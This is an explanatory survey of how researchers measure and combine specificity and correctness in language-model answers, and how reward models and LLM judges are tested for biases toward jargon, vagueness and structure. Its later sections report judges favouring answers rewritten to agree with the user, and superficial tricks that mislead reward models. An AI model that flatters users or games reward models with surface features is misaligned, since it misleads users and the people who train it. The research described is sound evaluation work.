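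Choosing which of two texts is more specific isn't necessarily easier than rating each one. In *PROMPT2BOX*, four people compared 50 pairs of questions, with "equally specific" as a third option. On average, two people agreed 45.3 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Agreement was low partly because many of the questions had little in common, so pairs of answers to the same question would probably be easier to compare.

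Agreement between two automatic scores can't replace human ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two LLM judges correlated at 0.531 with each other but only at 0.275 and 0.340 with people. The documentation study found a similar pattern on the Ansible sentences, where Qwen3-14B agreed more closely with SpeciTeller (0.771) than either did with the human ratings. Both scores may depend on the same surface cues.

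### Step 6: Test the decision itself

A score can match readers' judgments and still fail to improve a decision. D'Antonio and colleagues tested whether scores help in choosing among several revisions of a sentence. They took 60 sentences from the GitHub and Ansible documentation and assigned each a request to raise, lower or preserve its specificity. Two language models, Gemma 4 12B and GPT-OSS-120B, each wrote three revisions per sentence without access to any scores.

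The researchers then used each score to pick one revision. For a request to add detail, they picked the revision whose score rose most; for a request to remove detail, the one whose score fell most; and for a neutral request, the one whose score changed least. As a baseline, they always picked the first revision. One of the researchers rated every revision without knowing the request or the scores, and a choice succeeded if the rating matched the request.

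| Rule for choosing | Successes on Gemma's revisions | Successes on GPT-OSS-120B's revisions |
|---|---|---|
| First revision | 43 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| SpeciTeller | 50 of 60 | 34 of 60 |
| Ko and colleagues' later code, three runs | 45 or 46 of 60 | 34 to 36 of 60 |
| Granuscore | 48 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Consensus of all the scores | Not tested | 38 of 60 |

SpeciTeller gained 11.7 percentage points on Gemma's revisions, with a 95 percent interval from 1.7 to 21.7. On GPT-OSS-120B's revisions it gained 5.0 points, with an interval from -6.7 to 16.7, so it may not have helped. The consensus gained 11.7 points on GPT-OSS-120B's revisions, but the intervals are not adjusted for the number of rules tested, and one success among several could be luck. Halving the width of these intervals would take about four times as many sentences.

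Even on Gemma's revisions, the gain came almost entirely from requests to add detail. Those 18 requests accounted for six of SpeciTeller's seven extra successes, and the 20 neutral requests accounted for none. Choosing the longest revision might have done as well on the requests to add detail, but D'Antonio and colleagues didn't test this. Anyone repeating the experiment should include that baseline, since it takes almost no extra work.

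Across all 180 of GPT-OSS-120B's revisions, the change in SpeciTeller's score had a rank correlation of 0.570 with the human ratings. But this figure pools revisions that answered opposite requests. A score can separate added detail from removed detail quite well and still be little help in choosing among three attempts at the same request.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this problem on a much larger scale, with 5,000 prompts and four answers to each. An LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation was between prompts, which is irrelevant to someone choosing among answers to one of them. A better summary for such a choice is recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge achieves:

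$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{random choice}}{\text{best choice} - \text{random choice}}.$$

Each term is the average quality of the chosen answers. In Landesberg's example, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random, so the expected quality is 0.74 and the recovery is zero. Over the whole benchmark, the judge's recovery was 21 percent. Ties were a large part of the problem, since the judge gave two answers the same score in about two thirds of comparisons. Asking it which of two answers was better raised recovery from 21 to 61 percent on matched pairs, but a stricter test with four answers showed no such benefit.

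The candidates in such a test should be as similar to each other as they will be in use. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21 to 67 percent, although the judge was no better at choosing among good answers.

A score that agrees with a target measure on existing texts may still be no help in choosing revisions. Yang and Wang used a low-compute classifier to select paragraph rewrites for one of their acceptance predictors. The classifier and the predictor ranked existing papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.731. But their scores for rewrites of the same paper had an average correlation of -0.008, and choosing rewrites with the classifier was no better than choosing at random. Yang and Wang therefore recommend testing a score on the kind of revisions it will be used to select.

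The documentation study does not show whether choosing by score produces better documentation. One person rated all the revisions, in a separate session for each model, so the models' results could differ partly because that person rated differently from one session to the next. The ratings also covered only whether the specificity had changed as requested, so a revision that added a wrong version number could still have counted as a success. The models had instructions not to invent facts, but they received one sentence without its surrounding page.

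## Scoring specificity together with correctness

A more specific answer can be wrong in more ways. Anyone born on 4 August 1961 was born in 1961, so the date can't be right unless the year is. In general, if a claim $A$ entails a claim $B$, then

$$P(A) = P(B) \times P(A \mid B) \le P(B).$$

Suppose someone has a 70 percent chance of being right about a birth year and, when the year is right, gets the month and day right four times in seven. Their chance of being right about the full date is 40 percent. Adding a detail can never reduce the risk of error, because it multiplies the probability of being right by a number no greater than 1.

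The argument applies only to answers that one person or model could give with the same knowledge. Across people, detail and accuracy often go together, because a biographer who has seen the birth certificate gives more detail than a stranger and is right more often. The argument also applies only when one answer entails the other. "Paris" is more specific than "South America", but it is a much better guess for the birthplace of a French painter.

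### How much detail is worth the risk

Someone who isn't sure of a birth date can give the date, the year or the decade. In this invented example, a correct date is worth 1 to the reader, a correct year 0.7 and a correct decade 0.3. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, value $v$ when right and cost $c$ when wrong, its expected value is

$$pv - c(1 - p).$$

| Answer | Probability of being right | Value if right | Expected value, no penalty | Expected value, penalty of 1 |
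|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact date | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | -0.20 |
| Year | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Decade | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.285 | 0.235 |

A specificity score would rank the exact date highest because it doesn't account for the probability that each answer is correct. The year has the highest expected value if errors carry no penalty, and the decade does if the penalty is 1. The best choice changes from the year to the decade at a penalty of 0.82. Above a penalty of 5.7, the best choice is "I don't know", which scores 0.

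The values matter as much as the penalty. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, derive them from how far an answer narrows down the possibilities. For dates, they treat a range of 1,000 years as no information and a single day as full information:

$$G = \frac{\log(1000 / \text{width of the answer in years})}{\log(1000 \times 365)}.$$

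This gives a year a value of 0.54 and a decade 0.36. With these values and no penalty, the exact date in the example would score highest, at 0.40, compared with 0.38 for the year and 0.34 for the decade. With the penalty of 1 that Ellinger and Groh use, the decade clearly scores highest. A combined score is therefore hard to interpret unless its designer states both the values and the penalty.

### Are specific answers wrong more often?

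Ellinger and colleagues gave 16,689 questions from four benchmarks to six language models and compared the Granuscores of correct answers, wrong answers and non-attempts. Lower scores mean finer-grained text.

| Outcome | Model's answer | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 66.0 | 65.4 | 45.8 |
| Correct | 69.6 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| Not attempted | 72.5 | 67.2 | 48.7 |

Wrong answers were the finest-grained, which seems to fit the entailment argument, but the questions that models got wrong also asked for finer detail. The reference answers to those questions were 13.6 points finer than the reference answers to questions the models got right, nearly four times the difference between the models' own wrong and correct answers. A question about someone's birth village is harder than one about their birth country, and almost any answer to it will name a smaller place.

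Wrong answers were too coarse for the question, scoring on average 20.2 points above the reference, where higher means coarser. Correct answers scored 10.2 points above it. An answer's gap from the reference predicted failure only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.62 (0.5 is chance). Part of the difference between the two averages comes from differences between benchmarks, since accuracy ranged from 5 percent on FACTS Parametric to 43 percent on TruthfulQA and was lower where the reference answers were finer. We therefore can't conclude from the averages that extra detail caused the errors.

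A better test keeps the question and the model's answer fixed and only removes detail. Ellinger and Groh did this for the birth and death dates of prominent people. They cut each model's dates to the level of detail that gave the highest average value, which was the century for the smallest model and the year for the others. "Value" in the table is the average score per question, where a correct answer scores $G$, an error scores -1 and a non-answer scores 0.

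| Model | Accuracy as answered | Accuracy after coarsening | Value as answered | Value after coarsening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 13.8% | 87.1% | -0.74 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 74.5% | -0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | 84.0% | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 83.3% | -0.03 | 0.30 |

Many of the wrong dates contained a correct year or century, so here the extra detail turned correct information into errors. Part of the gain comes from the scoring rule, which counts an answer as wrong if it is more specific than the reference. If only a person's birth year is on record, an exact date with the right year would fail, while the year alone would pass. The first row also shows that high accuracy can mean little by itself. The smallest model became 87 percent accurate, but its answers were barely better than no answer because knowing the century is worth so little.

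Adding more facts lowers accuracy, much as adding finer ones does. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words and measured factual precision, the share of a text's claims that are true. Precision fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at about 500. It fell less for descriptions of things other than people, from 98.1 to 96.9 percent.

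One possible reason for the decline in precision is that early mistakes lead to later ones. To test this, Zhao and colleagues put errors into the first sentence and had the model continue. Precision in the first sentence fell by 14 points, but the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2 percent, against 90.8 without the added errors). Having more text to keep track of didn't explain the decline either. Precision fell further when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between topics, so the researchers concluded that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then runs short of them.

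With this small percentage decline, a 500-word biography has about 4.8 times as many true claims as a 100-word one and 8.6 times as many false ones, if the number of claims grows in proportion to length. Whether the longer biography is better depends on how much a false claim harms the reader.

### Grading answers at several levels of detail

Most question-answering benchmarks have reference answers at one level of detail. If the reference is a full date, a strict grader marks "1961" wrong, while a lenient one treats the year as being as good as the full date. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses a lenient grading prompt that accepts an answer with less information than the reference if it still answers the question correctly.

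Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, propose a method called GRANOLA that grades each answer against a list ordered from fine to coarse. For the author of *The Adding Machine*, the list is "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright". An answer counts as accurate if it matches any entry. If the finest entry it matches is number $i$, its informativeness is

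$$e^{-\lambda(i-1)},$$

and an answer that matches nothing gets 0. The user chooses $\lambda$, which sets how quickly the credit falls. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the three answers about the playwright earn 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

To build the lists, Yona and colleagues took 12,452 questions from an existing dataset, looked up Wikidata's short descriptions of the people and things involved, and had an LLM use these descriptions to write less specific answers. They checked 358 answers by hand and found them all correct. However, some lists were out of order, and a few entries were true but uninformative, such as "a music label" when the question asked which label represents a singer.

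A measure of similarity in meaning can't easily replace the ordered lists. When Yona and colleagues tried BLEURT, a trained measure of this kind, answers that matched the most specific reference averaged 0.83. Correct but less specific answers averaged 0.28, almost the same as the 0.26 for wrong answers.

Accepting coarser answers raised the accuracy of two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model, by only about 5 points, because the models rarely gave such answers. The researchers then tried Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), which samples several answers and has an LLM state the most specific thing that is consistent with all of them. For example, ChatGPT gave three different dates in 1958 for the birth of Mark Bils. All three were wrong, but the year was right.

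With DRAG, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. For the smaller PaLM 2 model, DRAG cut errors from 50 to about 36 percent. Prompts that let the model answer "I don't know" cut errors about as much, but one of them led it to decline 20 percent of the questions, compared with 7 percent for DRAG.

Accuracy at the finest level fell steeply for obscure subjects, but accuracy flattened out when a match at any level counted as correct. Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that models know coarse facts about obscure people. They also note that coarse answers are easier to guess, since a Russian-sounding name is enough to suggest "Russia" as a birthplace. Both knowledge and guessing probably contribute to the flat curve.

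GRANOLA's informativeness score gives 0 to both errors and "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than declining to answer. Ellinger and Groh show that the penalty for errors can change which model scores higher. They sampled 20 answers per question from each of four models, then trained each model to give the most specific value that at least 16 of its 20 answers shared, or "I don't know" if the answers disagreed too much. On dates, this training slightly lowered Qwen's average score when errors had no penalty, from 0.59 to 0.57, but raised it from 0.20 to 0.38 when each error had a penalty of 1.

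In a retest, DRAG improved the average value in six of eight comparisons with the unmodified models. But it needs 20 samples per question, and the smallest model sometimes repeated parts of the prompt instead of combining the answers.

Both methods rely on agreement between samples, but a model's samples can all agree on something false. All 20 of Gemma's samples implied that the chemist Harold Urey was born in 1898, but he was born in 1893. Giving only the year, which makes many other answers correct, doesn't help here.

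### Making uncertain claims less specific

A grader can measure how well a model chose its level of detail, but it can't change the text. Other methods do change the text, using an estimate of how likely each claim is to be true.

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) sample 100 answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing. The largest group gives the most specific claim. An LLM then adds the groups closest in meaning, a few at a time, and writes a vaguer claim to cover each enlarged set. For a question about when Brexit happened, the LLM might start with "2020", add "2019" first and add "2016" later.

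Jiang and colleagues must still decide how many of the samples a claim must cover. They try different coverage levels on a calibration set of questions with known answers, and use a statistical test to find the levels that keep the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. The guarantee applies to the average over similar questions, so any single claim can still be wrong.

The method was tested on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, with a small Llama 3 model supplying the answers. Accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer, and on the test half of the questions it stayed within the guaranteed range. The same was true on 4,289 easier questions that people had typed into Google.

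Jiang and colleagues report that the small model became more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2 percent in the original benchmark. But this isn't a fair comparison of the two models, because they relaxed the grading to accept less specific answers and GPT-4o wrote the vaguer claims.

They also used the results to train a model that rewrites claims to match a requested confidence level. The model did not change the founding date of the United States at the levels shown. For a man whose date of birth was less certain, it first gave only the year, which is sensible. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is uninformative.

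Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, apply a similar idea to long answers, where some claims are much safer than others. Their method, selective abstraction, has four stages:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. It splits the answer into short claims that each state one fact.
3. It rates its confidence in each claim. For any claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, rates those too, and keeps the most specific version above the threshold. If none qualifies, it drops the claim.
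4. It combines the surviving claims into a readable text.

To measure how much detail survives, Goren and colleagues estimate how far a claim narrows down the things it could be about. If $N$ is the number of people in Wikidata and $n$ is the number who fit the claim, its information is

$$I = 1 - \frac{\log n}{\log N}.$$

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. A claim scores higher for specificity when it fits fewer of these people, so "born in London" scores 0.39, "born in England" 0.28, and "is a person" 0. A false claim that someone was born in London also scores 0.39, so Goren and colleagues report specificity alongside risk, the share of claims that their fact-checking program could not support from Wikipedia.

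The experiment covered five models, with 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. Raising the confidence threshold lowers the risk but also removes information, and plotting one against the other gives a curve. The area under this curve summarises the average risk, so a smaller area is better. For every model, making doubtful claims vaguer gave a smaller area than deleting them. The reduction averaged 21 percent for biographies and 13 percent for the other questions, and the largest was 36 percent, for GPT-5.2 on biographies.

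Selective abstraction had less of an advantage over a simpler method, in which the model rewrote each doubtful claim freely without producing a series of vaguer versions. Selective abstraction's area was only 7 to 8 percent smaller on average. Most of the benefit seems to come from working claim by claim and softening claims instead of deleting them.

Deletion is still easier to build into a model. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let users specify what share of an answer's facts should be correct. To create training examples, they had Mistral-7B write biographies and estimate the probability that each fact was true. They then removed the least certain facts until the rest met the target according to FActScore, a program that splits a text into facts and checks them against Wikipedia. They trained the model on 3,302 of these shortened biographies and tested it on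 183 other people. The table shows how many responses met the requested share.

| Requested share of correct facts | No instruction | Instruction only | Instruction and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Telling the model how accurate to be did not help. Training helped, but at every level more than three quarters of responses still missed the target. Responses met the strictest target most often, probably because the model writes much less when asked for certainty, and a short text has fewer chances to contain an error.

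Gong and colleagues also compare the informativeness of responses, which they define as the number of facts in a response, right or wrong. They report that training produces more facts at the same level of accuracy. Because an invented detail counts as much as a true one, informativeness is only meaningful alongside accuracy.

### How vague answers can look accurate

Factual precision is as easy to inflate as a specificity score. If a biography makes ten claims and six are true, its precision is 60 percent. Deleting all but the safest claim raises precision to 100 percent. Keeping all ten claims and adding ten trivial truths, such as "she was a person" and "she lived on Earth", raises it to 80 percent (16 out of 20) without correcting any mistakes. Jiang and colleagues list this weakness among the known problems of FActScore, and they filtered for informative claims when they ran it.

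Putting correctness first and detail second doesn't solve the problem. Ellinger and Groh ranked correct answers above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above wrong answers, and the more specific of two correct answers won. They then compared the models' answers with fixed replies that contain almost no information, such as that a book "was written by an author". These replies won more often than they lost against every model, before and after training, because they are always true and the models were often wrong. Even against the trained Qwen model, which did best, they won 48 percent of comparisons and lost 33 percent.

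*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) also adjusts the detail of individual claims. It warns that vagueness could make weak systems appear trustworthy, and recommends reporting the share of supported claims together with the amount of detail that remains. In the biography example, this would show readers that the 100 percent came from a single claim.

An evaluator can combine specificity and correctness in one score by adding up the information in the true claims only. True but uninformative claims then add nothing, and deleting a true, informative claim lowers the score. False claims would not lower the score, so it also needs a penalty for each of them.

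Coarse answers can still be useful. A historian may need only the century of an event. Goren and colleagues found that people and LLM judges generally preferred the less specific responses to the originals, though the strength of the preference varied between models.

### Gating or weighting

There are two common ways to combine correctness and detail in one score. A weighted sum adds them:

$$S = w \times \text{correctness} + (1 - w) \times \text{detail}.$$

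A gate gives credit for detail only if the answer is correct, and may also subtract a penalty if the answer is wrong. The next table applies the gate with and without the penalty to the birth-date example, using the earlier values for detail. It adds "I don't know", which scores 0 for both qualities, and a made-up date that is almost certain to be wrong.

| Answer | Weighted sum, $w = 0.4$ | Weighted sum, $w = 0.8$ | Gate | Gate with penalty of 1 |
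|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact date | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.40 | -0.20 |
| Year | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Decade | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.285 | 0.235 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fabricated date | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | -1 |

With a low weight on correctness, the fabricated date scores higher than a decade that is 95 percent likely to be right. Any weight above 0.5 prevents a wrong answer from outscoring a correct one, because the difference in detail can't exceed 1. But at any weight below 1, a fabrication still scores higher than "I don't know", because the sum always gives some credit for detail. A gate removes that credit, and a gate with a penalty makes a fabrication score lower than "I don't know". A gate with a penalty is therefore the better default for short factual answers.

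A gate is less suitable for a whole long text. If a biography has 40 independent claims and each is 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 13 percent, so most such biographies would score zero, however useful they were. Requiring only 90 percent of the claims to be true would help, but a text with 89 percent true claims would then score the same as one with 10 percent. Applying the gate to each claim separately avoids both problems and still gives no credit for false detail.

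A gate also depends heavily on its fact-checker. Suppose a checker accepts every true answer but also accepts the same share of false ones at each level of detail. In the birth-date example without a penalty, the exact date becomes the best choice again once the checker misses more than 23 percent of errors. Missing errors is a particular danger when the checker is an LLM that knows no more than the model it is checking.

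A checker can also reject true details, which pushes answers towards vagueness. Zhao and colleagues found that FActScore agreed with people who could search the whole internet on only 70 percent of 786 facts, mainly because FActScore checks each fact against a single Wikipedia page. For example, it rejected a true statement about who directed a film because the statement was missing from the page of an actor in the film. Adding a web search for facts that Wikipedia did not support raised agreement to 89 percent. Obscure details are the most likely to be missing from any one source, so a checker that treats missing evidence as an error will penalise true details along with invented ones. A weighted sum reduces this penalty because a true answer that the checker rejects keeps its credit for detail, but fabrications get the same credit. Where sources are limited, recording a claim as "unverified"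 and giving it neither credit nor penalty is safer.

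## Testing whether a judge prefers jargon

Reward models and LLM judges have no explicit setting for technicality, so testing whether one favours jargon requires controlled edits, like those used to validate a specificity score. A counterfactual-pair test rewrites an answer into two versions that differ mainly in jargon and records which one the judge prefers. In 2025, Bharadwaj and colleagues ran this test on four reward models and three LLM judges and compared the models' choices with people's.

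### Building the pairs

The test has five steps:

1. GPT-4o answers a question as helpfully as it can. The 100 questions came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and each was a single sentence.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer with specialist terms and "advanced jargon" for a technically proficient audience.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the jargon version in simple language for non-experts.
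4. The judge compares the two rewrites, and the original answer plays no further part. A reward model scores each rewrite separately, while an LLM judge sees both and picks one or declares a tie.
5. Three people compare the same two rewrites, and the majority decides.

The second rewrite is necessary because LLMs also make changes they weren't asked to make. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed the double rewrite in *RATE* and demonstrated the problem with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and in one example the reward rose from -7.6 to -5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that begin with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel,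 the reward stayed at -5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

This correction assumes that unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature under test. The first assumption is doubtful for jargon, since an LLM that makes an answer more technical may add claims, and one that simplifies it may drop qualifications. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to change nothing else when it lengthened an answer, but their jargon instructions had no such rule. Anyone repeating the test should check whether the two versions differ in length or in the number of claims.

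### Skew and miscalibration

For each pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the judge prefers the jargon version and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|.$$

Skew is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers jargon, and miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the majority. The human skew is the average of $h_i$. The table applies these definitions to ten invented pairs.

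| Pair | Score, jargon version | Score, plain version | Human votes for jargon | Judge prefers | Majority prefers | Disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0 of 3 | Jargon | Plain | Yes |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 of 3 | Jargon | Plain | Yes |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1 of 3 | Jargon | Plain | Yes |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0 of 3 | Jargon | Plain | Yes |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3 of 3 | Jargon | Jargon | No |
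| 6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 of 3 | Plain | Jargon | Yes |
| 7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0 of 3 | Plain | Plain | No |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 of 3 | Plain | Plain | No |
| 9 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0 of 3 | Plain | Plain | No |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1 of 3 | Plain | Plain | No |

The judge's skew is 5/10, or 50 percent, and the human skew is 20 percent. The judge disagrees with the human majority on five pairs, so miscalibration is also 50 percent. A judge with the same skew as people can still be miscalibrated. If this judge had preferred jargon only in pairs 1 and 2, its skew would have been 20 percent, but it would have disagreed with the majority on pairs 1, 2, 5 and 6.

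It helps to know how much miscalibration to expect by chance. If a judge with skew $s$ picks its jargon versions at random, and the human skew is $h$, the expected miscalibration is

$$s + h - 2sh.$$

In the example, the miscalibration is 0.5 + 0.2 - 0.2, or 50 percent, so the invented judge agrees with people no more often than it would by chance. A judge that always preferred the plain version would have a miscalibration of only 20 percent.

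### What the reward models preferred

The reward models preferred the jargon version in fewer than half of pairs (47.5 percent on average), but that was more than twice as often as human majorities did (20.9 percent). Miscalibration was above 50 percent.

With these two skews, the chance formula gives a miscalibration of 48.5 percent. So the reward models disagreed with the majority about as often as random choices with the same skew would have.

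Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped pairs with ties or fully split votes, which left 91, and reported an agreement rate of 77.3 percent. They counted a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, which implies that only 29 of the 91 votes were unanimous. If every voter had a 30 percent chance of picking jargon on every pair, about 37 percent of votes would have been unanimous and jargon would have won about 22 percent of the majorities. The actual results are close to these figures. People clearly preferred plain language overall, but there is little sign that they agreed on which answers were better with jargon, and a judge can't predict those exceptions if they are mostly chance.

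Majority voting also makes the human preference for plain language look stronger than it is among individual voters. If none of the votes in the 91 pairs were ties, at least 30 percent of the votes went to the jargon version. In that case, the reward models preferred jargon at most about 18 percentage points more often than individual voters did, compared with 27 points more often than the majorities did.

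### LLM judges and vague answers

The three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, differed from people most on length and vagueness, two of the other features Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. They also chose the answer rewritten to agree with the user in about 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people chose it in about 50 percent. The judges' jargon results appear only in a chart, without an exact figure. The 47.5 percent applies only to the reward models.

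In the vagueness test, GPT-4o rewrote answers as broad overviews that touched on many points without explaining them, then rewrote each overview to explain one relevant point in depth at about the same length. The reward models preferred the vague version in about 61 percent of pairs, far more often than people did, and their miscalibration again exceeded 50 percent. The LLM judges also favoured vague answers too much.

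A judge can therefore favour technical wording without favouring detail. The same reward models preferred vague answers to in-depth ones, so their preference for jargon does not seem to be a harmless preference for precise information. Breadth or layout may better explain why they chose the vague answers. In one example, the vague answer about research on clarifying questions had headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". In pairs that tested structure, the reward models preferred the more structured answer 89.5 percent of the time.

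This result seems to conflict with *JudgeProfile*, which found that LLM judges tend to prefer more specific answers. The results may differ because the two works measured different things. A vague overview that mentions ten topics could count as quite specific if an evaluator gives credit for each topic. The vagueness test also used mostly questions about language-processing research, and three of the researchers did the voting because the questions needed expertise.

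### Where the preference might come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a cause in the Skywork preference data, which all four reward models were trained on. Each example contains a chosen answer and a rejected one. In a sample of 2,500 examples, when only one of the two answers had jargon, the one with jargon was chosen 54.4 percent of the time. They suggest that the reward models learned this slight association and relied on it too much.

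The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from this figure. In ordinary data, an answer with jargon may win because its writer knew the subject. The imbalance is also small. If fewer than about 500 examples had jargon in only one answer, 54.4 percent would be statistically compatible with an even split. Training one reward model on the original data and another on data without the imbalance would test the explanation directly.

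The reward models also preferred jargon less often than the training labels did, with a skew of 47.5 percent against 54.4 percent. The labels differed more from the new volunteers' votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon stands out more when it is the main difference between two answers. The reward models may have learned to treat jargon as roughly neutral from data in which it did little harm, and then been compared with people who disliked it in isolation.

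### Retraining on counterfactual data

To reduce the preference, Bharadwaj and colleagues took examples in which neither answer had jargon and had GPT-4o add some to the rejected answer. They kept the chosen answer unchanged as the winner. They then trained each reward model further on 750 of these examples and 250 additional ones from Chatbot Arena, sampled to keep jargon about as common as in the original data. They treated the other features similarly. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

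| Feature | Change in skew | Interval | Change in miscalibration | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | -25.8 | -39.1 to -12.5 | -17.0 | -31.1 to -2.9 |
| Vagueness | -29.8 | -43.2 to -16.5 | -22.7 | -36.0 to -9.4 |
| Length | -15.2 | -29.7 to -0.7 | -3.4 | -17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | -10.0 | -20.2 to 0.2 | 4.7 | -5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | -7.9 | -22.8 to 6.9 | 3.8 | -11.0 to 18.7 |

Retraining reduced the jargon skew to about 22 percent, close to the human figure. The interval for the improvement in miscalibration excludes zero but is wide, running from 3 to 31 points. The intervals were calculated as if the results before and after retraining came from separate samples, but both come from the same pairs, so a paired calculation would probably give narrower intervals.

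Under the chance formula, lowering the skew from 47.5 to 21.7 percent would reduce expected miscalibration by 15 points even if the reward models still picked at random which jargon versions to prefer. That accounts for nearly all of the 17-point drop. The reward models learned to prefer jargon less often, but there is little evidence that they learned when people want it.

A reward model could achieve this by penalising all jargon, since GPT-4o added jargon only to losing answers. The test would barely show this overcorrection, because people preferred the plain version in four fifths of pairs. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same, but Bharadwaj and colleagues call it a coarse measure of usefulness. Retraining may already have overcorrected for structure. The reward models' skew for structure matched people's beforehand, and miscalibration rose after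 retraining lowered the skew, though the interval includes zero.

Other work also suggests checking for side effects. Reber and colleagues found that a reward model from the company NCSOFT, which was meant to correct several biases, including one towards length, may have started to penalise complexity. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a case in which two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Correcting for jargon could similarly lead a judge to penalise an answer that uses the exact term a specialist needs.

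Retraining also needs a control group, because any extra preference data might improve a reward model. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained three reward models on examples whose rejected answers contained superficial features, including formal or technical wording, and compared them with copies retrained on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks mislead reward models.

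| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data produced 60 to 71 percent of the gain. On the benchmark's style category, it did as well as the targeted data or slightly better. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not report this comparison, so some of their improvement might also have come from extra training of any kind.

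Editing a reward model may work better than retraining it. Many reward models end by multiplying an internal representation of the answer by a list of weights. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) finds the direction in that representation that varies with a feature such as length, and reduces the weights along it. Across five reward models, its best version raised average accuracy on three bias tests by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Retraining on counterfactual pairs raised it by only 2.0, 4.2 and about 3.5 points, and made one reward model worse on two of the tests. *HARVE* (2026), which introduced RewardHackBench, also found that, for the tricks it targeted, editing the weights worked better than retraining. However, jargon isn't one of the seven features *BiasReducer* edited, and a direction for jargon might be hard to separate from one for expertise.

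### Whose preference counts as correct

The human votes came from members of the public in the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research volunteers. They spoke fluent English and had passed a screening test for AI-related tasks, but they didn't need any knowledge of the question's subject. GPT-4o had written one version for experts and the other for non-experts, so most voters were the intended readers of only the non-expert version. The human skew of 20.9 percent is therefore a fair estimate of the public's preferences, but a poor one for specialists.

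The LLM judges also received no description of the reader except that a real user had asked the question, so a judge that assumed an expert reader would have appeared biased. There is some evidence that the reader matters. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of an assistant for people taking a test, experts thought that answers adapted to their expertise suited them better than standard ones, while non-experts thought the opposite. But the adapted answers were also wordier, so the difference may not be due to jargon.

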